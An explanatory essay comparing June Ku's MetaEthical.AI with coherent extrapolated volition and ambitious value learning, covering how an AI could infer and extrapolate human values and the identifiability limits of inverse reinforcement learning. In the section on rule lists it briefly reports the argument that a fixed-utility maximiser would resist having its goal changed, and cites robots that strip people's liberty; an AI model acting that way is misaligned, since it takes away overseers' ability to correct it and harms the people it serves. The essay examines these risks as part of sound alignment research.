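# June Ku's MetaEthical.AI compared with coherent extrapolated volition and ambitious value learning

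## The problem of specifying human values, and three proposals

MetaEthical.AI is a computer program that defines the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI) as acting on the values that people would hold if they lived up to their own standards for choosing values. June Ku, who came to the subject from academic philosophy and programming, published it in 2019 with an introductory essay, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Nobody can run the program on a real person because it requires unlimited computing power and a complete description of a human brain. Ku wrote it to state exactly what a very capable AI ought to be trying to do. Two older ideas have the same purpose: coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and ambitious value learning, from Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018).

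### The specification problem

Shah offers ambitious value learning as a candidate solution to what he calls the specification problem, the task of defining how we want an AI to behave. Because he emphasizes definition, even a hopelessly impractical scheme can count as a solution, as long as one could in theory work out from it what the AI would do, perhaps with infinite computing power or by asking a human unlimited questions. Shah would prefer a definition with an efficient version but does not require one.

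Assuming unlimited computation and data separates two ways an AI can fail. It might have the wrong goal, or it might pursue the right goal badly. Shah's examples of the second kind include acting on an estimate of the goal before it has settled, relying on an estimate in a new setting where it is no longer valid, and getting stuck on a poor answer while learning. The assumption lets him set these aside and ask only whether the goal was right. A definition that fails even under this assumption has a serious problem, but one that succeeds may still be useless if nobody can find a workable approximation to it.

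Shah also assumes a simple picture of the AI, and admits that he is stipulating it. The AI has an explicit utility function, which scores (or in some versions only ranks) outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and it takes whichever action has the highest expected score. For example, an agent that gives 10 points to one outcome, 4 to a second and 0 to a third will prefer an even gamble between the first and the third, worth 5 on average, to the certainty of the second. On this picture, specifying the behaviour we want means specifying a utility function.

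### Why not a list of moral rules?

Yudkowsky argued against the obvious way to specify good behaviour, which is to write down a few principles and have the AI follow them. His examples were the Ten Commandments and the Three Laws of Robotics.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that a short list of rules leaves out most of what people care about. If everything people care about were a sum of, say, 245 components, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, ten rules would convey at best rough versions of the first ten. An AI that maximised those ten would give up any amount of the other 235 to get slightly more of them. Yudkowsky points to the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but take away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. He grants that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the sum is only a model, but the argument depends on little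 more than the claim that people care about many things and that no short list covers them.

Another argument is that the people who write the rules may be wrong, as earlier generations were wrong about slavery. A system that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to stop anyone from changing it, since the change would make things worse according to its present function. The mistake would then be permanent. Yudkowsky complained that nobody with a favourite set of principles had planned for those principles being mistaken.

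He also thought the whole approach was anthropomorphic, because moral rules make sense to a listener who already shares human psychology, and a mind built from scratch would not share it. This argument is weaker now that language models trained on human writing interpret a rule such as "do no harm" much as people do. The arguments from omission and error do not depend on how well the AI understands the rules.

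Later authors drew the same conclusion. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, recommended a system that discovers what goals we would want upon reflection, rather than any specific moral theory. Ku holds that human values have so much hidden complexity that missing a single dimension could lead to very bad results. Shah observes that small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results, and suggests that machine learning might find a good goal in data.

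All three proposals replace the list with a procedure that leads to the values. This helps, but less than it seems to. A commenter on Shah's post objected that a person still has to write the procedure, which must identify which part of the world is the human, handle people's inconsistency, and choose among the many goals that fit the same actions. A mistake in the procedure can do as much harm as a rule missing from the list. Shah largely agreed.

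### The three proposals

**Coherent extrapolated volition.** Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred chooses A, but in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to its own ideals, and would act where those wishes agree. To get from Fred's brain to his volition, the AI does "something complicated", which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" and leaves for later work. He meant CEV only as a starting program that would find out what code humanity wants to run, and that code might not extrapolate anyone's volition. He added that he might scrap the idea within a year.

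**Ambitious value learning.** This proposal builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. In IRL, the machine instead observes behaviour and infers the reward that the agent is pursuing. Much work on IRL aims at imitation, which at best lets a machine do as well as the people it copies. Shah calls value learning "ambitious" when the goal is a utility function that covers everything people care about. An AI maximising such a function could do better for people than they could do for themselves. He described the idea in order to examine it, and said in the comments that he would argue it was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

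**MetaEthical.AI.** Ku set out to replace Yudkowsky's "something complicated" with code. She needed two philosophical subjects, both named in the title of her essay. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what would make them true. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a brain state mean one thing rather than another. Ku needed it because a program that starts from neurons has to find beliefs and wishes among them. The program's central function takes a model of the world and a set of models of human brains, and returns a utility function for an AI. To do this, it attributes beliefs and preferences to each brain, derives the values each person would reach by their own standards, and merges the results. Ku stays neutral on what those standards are and has the program find them in the brains.

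### What each proposal takes as given

Yudkowsky assumes an AI that is already generally intelligent and can model a person's mind from a complete readout of their brain or from something more approximate. The AI itself does the extrapolating, a task he considered "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for an ordinary computer program. He hoped to build such a system, so he does not assume unlimited computation. Where a person's future wishes are too hard to compute, the AI should treat them as uncertain, and if the uncertainty grows too great, it should stop and call a programmer.

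In the idealised version, Shah assumes unlimited computation and behavioural data. The AI could go beyond records of real life by putting a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of how they got there, and observing what they do. One reader doubted that this would help, because people given a different past would be different people with different values, so the observations might not fit a single utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and adding only new experiences. If even that would produce a different person with different values, he thought, it would be a problem for any scheme in which an AI maximises a utility function for humans, not just his.

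Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, is a set of variables with a rule for each one that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. For a lamp, the rule might be that the light is on when the switch is on and the bulb is intact. Such a model also predicts the effects of interventions. If someone removes the bulb, the light goes off but the switch stays where it was, which a record of how lights and switches vary together would not be enough to establish. Given a causal model of a brain, Ku's program can work out how the brain would respond to every possible input, including inputs it will never receive. She says that a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain in full detail, would probably work too. In the discussion of her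 second post, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), she acknowledged also assuming that an oracle or the AI's own world model has already determined what kinds of things the world contains.

Ku therefore assumes much more information than Shah does. Anyone with a complete causal model of a brain and its surroundings could generate all of Shah's behavioural data by simulation, and would also know the brain's inner workings. One of the main points on which the two proposals differ is whether those inner workings settle questions that behaviour leaves open.

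### "AIXI for Friendliness"

Ku sums up her project as "AIXI for Friendliness". Friendliness is Yudkowsky's old word for the objective of an AI that is good for humanity. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent considers every program that could be producing its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. No computer can carry this out, but researchers can reason about this ideal and approximate it.

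The reward in AIXI comes from outside, and the definition doesn't address whether it is worth pursuing. With her phrase, Ku claims to have supplied the missing half in the same spirit, as a goal stated exactly but impossible to compute in practice. When a commenter suspected that her code contained steps nobody knows how to compute, she replied that the only one she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She thought the rest was computable, with a running time she described as "super-duper exponentially exponential".

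The comparison with Hutter's definition makes MetaEthical.AI look better than it is in one respect. Hutter's definition fits into a single equation, and mathematicians have proved theorems about it. Ku's is a program of many procedures, several of which rely on a contestable philosophical position, and a reader has to judge them one by one. She accepts this, and has called the work a scaffold in which others could swap one theory for another.

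In the discussion of a later presentation, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku defended having an uncomputable ideal. She wrote that a scaled-down AI would have to guess at people's values from ordinary data about them, but that it would still need an accurate concept of what its guesses are approximating.

### Code, talks and reception

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language whose operations follow set theory. She chose it over conventional mathematical notation, in which she had little experience, because it could express almost the same content and had a compiler to catch mistakes. In the comments on the 2019 essay, she estimated that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were generally the easier functions, tested in simple cases, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real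 one. She expected many remaining bugs, mostly minor. Such tests can catch errors in individual procedures, but they are not evidence that the whole program would identify the right values for an actual human.

Within months, Ku released a more readable version, a draft outline of about 4,800 words, before a question session with the AI and Philosophy working group at the University of California, Berkeley, on 4 December 2019. Ku's April 2021 talk focused more on the intuitions behind the theory and included questions from Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, and from a reading group.

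Ku seems to have published nothing on MetaEthical.AI since that talk except replies to comments on it. As of 28 July 2026, her profile on the discussion forum LessWrong lists no later post about it. The newest item there is a joint post on how to find concepts inside language models, which Kaarel Hänni wrote for a team, including Ku, from a research programme's winter 2022 cohort. Its subject is different but its method is related, since Hänni credits a talk by Ku for the idea of identifying a concept by its relations to other concepts.

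MetaEthical.AI has drawn a small and mostly friendly response. LessWrong's *Metaethics* page shows 21 points and seven comments for the 2021 talk. One early reader thought the assumptions made the approach unworkable in practice but possibly useful as a model of the ideal, like AIXI. A commenter on the talk was unconvinced by Ku's metaethics and preferred designs with fewer commitments. Ku conceded that a program with a built-in metaethical theory might be brittle, but hoped it could include checks on whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought".

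A commenter on *formal alignment*, a post about mathematical goals that should lead to good outcomes whatever system maximises them, raised a different doubt. The commenter wrote that MetaEthical.AI doesn't meet this standard because it describes the machinery of the agent. This looks like a misreading, since the agents whose machinery Ku describes are the humans, and the result is a utility function that any system could maximise.

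The highest praise for MetaEthical.AI comes from one commentator, Mitchell Porter, who called it "arguably the most serious attempt to develop CEV in detail" in an October 2025 forum comment. He named two comparable efforts, Vanessa Kosoy's superimitation and Tamsin Leake's QACI. He said he had once regarded Ku, Kosoy and Leake as the heirs of CEV but now follows a broader list of ideas.

### Three steps

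Ku's outline summarizes her theory in one sentence that contains three tasks. The first is to find out what a person values. The second is to extrapolate those values to what the person would value after better reflection. The third is to combine the results across people, for which Ku uses a social welfare function, a rule that turns many individual utility functions into one. Any proposal to have an AI act on human values must include these steps in some form or give a reason for omitting one.

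## Working out what one person values

Ambitious value learning starts from behaviour, so it can succeed only if behaviour reveals what a person wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined this in a post that Shah included in his series on value learning. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is "easy" only in that it assumes away every practical difficulty, and he thought it remained wide open.

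### Why behaviour needs an error model

The table predicts the person perfectly, but an AI that copied it would play chess as badly as the person and forget the same appointments. To do better, the AI has to discard some of the behaviour as mistakes and use the rest as a guide to what the person wants. It separates the two with an error model, which is an account of how a person's choices depart from what the person wants. Christiano called the error model "the main affair" for that reason.

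The error models in use are simple. In a common one, noisy rationality, people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If tea is worth 2 units to someone and coffee is worth 1, she picks tea with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. An observer who sees how often she picks each can use the formula to infer that tea is worth one unit more to her. This works if her errors are random, but people also repeat the same errors, and under the formula a frequent choice counts as a valued one. If a man gambles away his wages every Friday because he overrates his chances, an observer who assumes he knows the odds will conclude that he likes losing money.

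Christiano doubted that a good error model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it selects for accurate prediction, and the table already predicts perfectly. In a narrow task such as driving somewhere, people are close enough to rational that a crude model is enough. He didn't expect a crude model to work for designing a city or running a company.

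### The tea drinker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the difficulty mathematically. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy π specifies what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

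Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and always produces the same policy. Knowing a person's policy therefore rules out no reward function. An AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

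Consider a woman who picks tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts of her fit:

| Account | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What an AI serving this reward would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | Tea |
| Perfectly irrational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Coffee |
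| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores | Either |

Asking her would not help, because her answers are also behaviour and the table already contains them. Someone who hates tea but reliably acts against her own aims will say that she loves tea, because saying so gets her more tea.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the tea-hater, even though most people would call that account contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity as their measure of simplicity. Any planner and reward that fit the woman's behaviour together produce π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But a few extra instructions can turn π into any of the three accounts. For the tea-lover, they would be "give 1 point to whatever π does, and choose the highest score". All three accounts are therefore about as simple as an explanation of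 her behaviour can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the true account of anyone's values has a counterpart of about the same complexity with exactly the opposite reward. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account has the shortest description.

The tea-lover account seems sensible for a single choice of drinks, but applying it to the woman's whole life would mean that everything she does is exactly what she wants, including every mistake and every purchase she regrets. An AI with that reward function would have no reason to help her do anything differently.

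Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the account we would accept is more complex than these degenerate ones. An acceptable account would need details about the strength of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the true account would still be tied with its opposite on simplicity.

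The reversal of signs matters because an AI takes the reward out of the pair and maximises it alone, so the minus signs no longer cancel. We could also rewrite many scientific theories with two minus signs that cancel, but nobody would care which version was true, because both make the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Finding preferences in order to satisfy them is a different purpose, and the most convenient description for prediction may not serve it.

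It may still be possible to know what someone wants, since people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

### What newer work on inverse reinforcement learning adds

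Much of the later work studies how much an observer can recover after assuming a particular planner. Even if the planner is known and close to optimal, more than one reward fits the person's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation, and β is the discount on future rewards, then adding Φ(now) − βΦ(next) to the reward at every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is because each −βΦ(next) along a path cancels against the Φ(now) of the following step, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting point. An observer therefore cannot tell from any amount of data whether the extra terms are there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions.

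This ambiguity is harmless as long as actions have the same consequences as they did during the observations, but the extra terms may no longer cancel if the AI uses the learned reward where the consequences differ. Watching people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments' dynamics differ enough, the learned reward will transfer to new environments even though it is still not unique.

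Assuming the wrong planner is more dangerous. According to the review of earlier work in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward, and when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. The paper proposes learning the connection between behaviour and reward from examples. Someone has to supply the correct rewards for those examples, so this moves the normative assumption into the training data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which errors several popular models can tolerate. It concludes that nobody will realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

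Other researchers are building more realistic models of people. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for sophisticated agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and infers preferences from someone who is still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the identifiability question to an agent's picture of the world as well as its goals, because that picture affects what the agent will do when circumstances change.

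Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that a bias can be impossible to detect from a person's choices. They model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, but misperceives some of them. Suppose the person notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to succeed 70% of the time. A person who perceived every outcome correctly, and whose option succeeded 70% of the time, would behave identically. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which person they are watching, however long they watch.

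They found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which people explain away more failures the more confident they already are. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. With enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as desired. The test can fail to detect a fixed bias like the one above, and it is still an open question whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias.

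Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because it applies even when the observer knows the person's whole policy, including how the person would respond to rigged failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of person, both of whom learn and choose by a known rule.

### Ku's decision algorithm

Yudkowsky left this step to the AI, but Ku specifies a method. Her program takes a causal model of a brain and looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements. A decision algorithm is a formal model of a decision-maker's degrees of belief, preferences and decisions. The preferences include standards for what to value.

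Each candidate comes with a mapping that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. The mapping must pass a consistency test. Ku draws this test from the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must always give the same answer as translating the brain state first and then letting the algorithm compute the decision. In simplified notation, if T is the brain's next step, D is the algorithm's next step and f is the translation, then f(T(b)) = D(f(b)) for every brain state b.

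A pocket calculator passes a similar test. We can read its voltages as "2 + 3" and do the sum ourselves, or let the circuit run and read the final voltages as "5". Both methods must give the same answer for every sum that someone could enter, which excludes an object that happens to show the right answer once.

Many translations of the same brain could pass, so the program has to choose among them. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the criteria:

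- **Compression.** The algorithm should give a short description of how the brain changes from state to state. This counts against translations that are little more than long lists of special cases.
- **Probabilistic coherence.** The degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and fit the person's own picture of what causes what. Someone who is 70% sure of rain should be 30% sure of no rain.
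- **Instrumental rationality.** The person should mostly choose what serves their preferences, given their beliefs. Ku applies this to their standards for what to value as well as to their ordinary preferences.
- **Ambition.** The algorithm should explain as much as possible. Otherwise a neat account of one small part of the brain could beat a messier account of the whole person.

These criteria can conflict. An algorithm that includes someone's real biases may describe the brain more accurately but portray the person as less rational, so the result depends on how the program weighs accuracy against rationality.

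In her 2019 essay Ku summarised part of this as "maximizing charity". In philosophy, the principle of charity is to interpret people, where possible, as making sense and believing mostly true things. Ku appealed to it in a separate discussion of consciousness, arguing that we need a very good reason to choose an interpretation that makes almost everything a person says false over one that makes much of it true. Her program applies charity mostly by favouring interpretations that make the person coherent and instrumentally rational.

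### What the preferences are about

An AI also needs to know what a preference refers to. It could find a state in the woman's brain that works like a desire and still not know that the desire is for tea.

Ku starts with sense data, such as a particular smell or patch of colour. In her theory, the brain state for a sensation refers in the first instance only to its own occurrence. More complex thoughts combine these elements using logic and causal relations, so "tea" might mean roughly "whatever in that cup causes this smell and this colour". The program attributes a thought about an external cause only if that explains the brain better than a thought about the sensation alone. Suppose the woman has a cold and can't smell anything, but still reaches for the cup because she saw someone fill it from the teapot. A desire for what normally causes the smell would explain this, but a desire for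 the smell itself would not.

Ku calls her view neo-descriptivist. On this view, a term has an intension, roughly a rule for what the term would refer to in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals in our world, but they differ in meaning because they would apply to different animals in other worlds. The intension depends only on what goes on inside the brain, so it can help explain behaviour, while the reference also depends on the outside world.

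A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk doubted that the inside of the brain was enough to determine what a person values. The commenter's example was a thermostat whose spring opens or closes a switch. We can't say what temperature it is "trying" to reach until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest such systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that referring to the outside world takes causal reasoning, which a thermostat lacks. This is a reasonable answer for people, who do reason about causes, but the descriptions they use to refer to things can be wrong. If someone's deepest wish is for the good of an immortal soul and there are no souls, the description refers to nothing, and the program has to ignore the wish or find a substitute.

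### Does the brain settle what behaviour leaves open?

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a person's brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not without a function that mapped the model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on this issue was coming.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between knowing what an agent does, knowing its internal workings, and knowing which of those workings are its beliefs or preferences. Ku assumes knowledge of the internal workings and has to derive which are beliefs and which are preferences. Armstrong argues that a wiring diagram and a preference for simplicity are not enough to derive these labels. If two components have the same connections, we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". We can also shrink both components until they only pass information along,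 and label everything else "action selector", which amounts to the creature-of-habit account. That labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where one component ends and the next begins.

One reader objected that such boundaries add little to the length of a description, and that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else, though he thought this was worth investigating empirically.

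Ku's program can use more than simplicity to interpret the tea drinker. Suppose a cluster of neurons in her brain fires more strongly for tea than for coffee, and her hand moves towards whichever drink makes it fire more. We can interpret the firing as liking and say that she picks the drink she likes most, or interpret it as disliking and say that she picks the drink she dislikes most. Both interpretations pass Ku's consistency test and are about equally short, so looking inside the brain has not helped us choose between them. Only the instrumental rationality criterion excludes the second.

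The internal evidence does help in judging the account that treats the woman as a creature of habit. The rationality criterion does not count against this account, since someone with no preferences cannot act against them. But the account does badly on ambition because it leaves the neurons and the comparison between drinks unexplained. Another woman's brain might connect the offer of a drink directly to the word "tea", with no comparison in between, and for her the habit account would be right. Even if the two women behaved identically in every situation, Ku's program could tell them apart, which no method that uses only behaviour could do.

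Extending the tea-lover account to everything a person does creates the opposite problem, because it makes every action rational. Internal evidence helps where a mistake comes from a false belief. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, and a causal model of his brain would show that his choice changes when that belief changes. Internal evidence helps less with a bias such as anchoring, in which seeing a high number makes someone offer a higher price. The person may want to pay more after seeing high numbers, or may want a bargain and misjudge the price because of the number. Instrumental rationality favours the first interpretation, but most people would favour the second. Ku can appeal to the person's own standards for good decisions, but the program must first find those standards in the brain, using the same criteria.

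Ku answers part of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Under her criteria, not every reward function is acceptable, and she does not rely on simplicity alone to choose among them. But their main conclusion stands, because her criteria of coherence and rationality are themselves normative assumptions that no brain scan could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann recommended looking for a minimal set of such assumptions, and Ku's list is best understood as a proposal for one.

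The proposal is contestable because people disagree about what rationality requires, and a program designed to favor interpreting people as rational has to use one of the disputed standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

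The commenter who brought up the thermostat made a similar point about Ku's talk of better explanations. A being that knew the state of every particle in someone's brain could predict which button the person would press without mentioning beliefs or desires, and more accurately than any psychologist. If attributing a belief is a better explanation, the commenter asked, "better explanation for whom?" The commenter would want to tell such a being to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

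Ku had already explained in the same exchange that she is a functionalist. She holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires if they play the right role, and that beliefs and desires are therefore real. This answers the suspicion that there is nothing in the brain to find, but it leaves open who decides which role is right. In practice, Ku decides by writing the criteria into the program. If people interpret each other by roughly the same criteria, the program does what the commenter wanted. Armstrong suspects that people use much richer criteria. His examples include the assumptions that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes in preferences usually accompany a personal crisis, and that a red face and shouting mean anger.

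## Extrapolating from present values to considered values

Even a correct account of what someone wants today may be a poor guide for an AI, because people act on false beliefs and have desires they would rather be without. Extrapolation is meant to correct for both.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred the empty box A, as he asks, would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. This better-informed Fred is so similar to the present one that we say Fred wants box B, and hardly notice that we have imagined a different person and asked what he would choose.

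The harder the question, the more the imagined person differs from the real one. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask what he would want an AI's code to look like. To answer, he would need years of education, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise the man he would become, and thinks Freds with different histories would probably write different AIs. Still, today's Fred has wishes that bear on the question. Although he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

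### CEV's conditions for one person

CEV's condition of knowing more covers the diamond example. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would find and prefer a much simpler way after another week of thought. He extends the phrase to include thinking better as well as longer.

Extrapolating people as more like who they wish they were matters most in moral cases. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops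 believing in celestial beings. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate our volition the way we would want it to. Before using a desire to work out Fred's volition, the AI checks whether Fred would want that desire included.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, sorts the individual conditions into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", which means better self-knowledge and, to some degree, better self-control. Its example is a man who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness of heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions showing bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, he would change his mind.

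The same page includes the caveat that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. The answer seems easy for Fred, because he identifies with the part of himself that condemns murder. But the condition favours whichever part of himself a person endorses, which may not be the kinder part. Someone else might regard his scruples as weakness and wish to be rid of them, and extrapolating that wish would make him more dangerous.

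### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong or become unreliable. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone may be sure not to want a banana if he gets one, and sure to complain if he doesn't.
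- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance. Yudkowsky thought that people helping each other should keep to short distances, because we predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. On this view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a person helping him should treat his answer as final.

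Yudkowsky allowed an AI to go further, but would let it prevent an outcome more readily than cause one. If there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, that is a weak reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying all cheesecake. In an addition to the paper, he demoted his rules about how much influence a volition should have to rules for a pleasant society, which might or might not belong in the starting program.

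### A procedure meant to rewrite itself

Yudkowsky left the method for computing Fred's volition from Fred's brain to an unspecified "dynamic". He warned that describing a process as extrapolating Fred's volition guarantees nothing, since the same description could be applied to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

CEV was only a starting program, so the programmers would not need to get everything right the first time. If people turned out not to want their extrapolated volitions to run anything, the system would replace itself or shut down.

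But Yudkowsky also wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The first version has to be well defined in an engineering sense and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Self-revision can only repair a procedure that is already roughly correct, since a program that consulted a potted plant would also consult the plant when choosing a successor.

According to Arbital, even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. Developers might therefore first need to build an AI that has learned to understand what people mean by their instructions, and then tell it to carry out CEV. Under that plan, nobody would write the procedure down formally.

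### Ku's version of the step

Ku does try to write down how the extrapolation works. Its standard comes from the person's higher-order utility function, which scores decisions about what to value or how to decide. Fred's belief that hatred is never a reason to kill might be part of this function. Ku's theory is neutral about the content of these standards, but she suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two are consistent.

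She defines a person's rational utility function as the one their decision algorithm would arrive at if it made "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". At first she tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, much as one might learn someone's rules for a calculation and then finish the sum oneself. She came to think that brains are too messy for this. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program instead simulates every possible continuation of the person, meaning every way they could develop from their present state. It then combines the utility functions of all these future selves with a social welfare function and gives each a weight that depends on three things:

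- **Optimality of prescriptions** is how well the continuation's decisions about what to value satisfy the person's higher-order standards.
- **Agential identity** is how far the continuation is still the same agent. It falls when values change for reasons unrelated to the person's standards, such as noise, bias or mere association.
- **Likelihood** is how probable it is that the person would develop in that way.

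Ku added agential identity because simulating many futures creates many chances to stray from the original person. She wanted to uncover that person's dispositions, not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

Most of CEV's conditions for one person have some counterpart here, though the fit is often loose:

| In CEV | Nearest counterpart in Ku's theory |
|---|---|
| Knew more | The AI's model of the world, and continuations in which the person learns more |
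| Thought faster | Continuations in which the person reasons further |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Higher-order utility function, through the optimality weight |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Higher-order standards for how to decide |
| Spread | Likelihood |
| Distance | Agential identity |
| Had grown up farther together | None |
| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted (the procedure may replace itself) | None |

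Ku's theory needs almost no extrapolation to handle the case of Fred and the diamond, because her program has already separated his beliefs from his preferences. If he wants the box with the diamond, box B satisfies that preference even if he believes the diamond is in another box. Continuations matter when new facts or arguments would change what a person wants for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's distance and Ku's agential identity measure different things. Someone who reasoned carefully for a thousand years, always by his own standards, might reach conclusions that his present self could not follow. Yudkowsky would count that as a long distance and be wary of acting on the conclusions. Ku's identity score could still be nearly perfect, because it depends on what caused the change, not on whether the earlier person would understand it.

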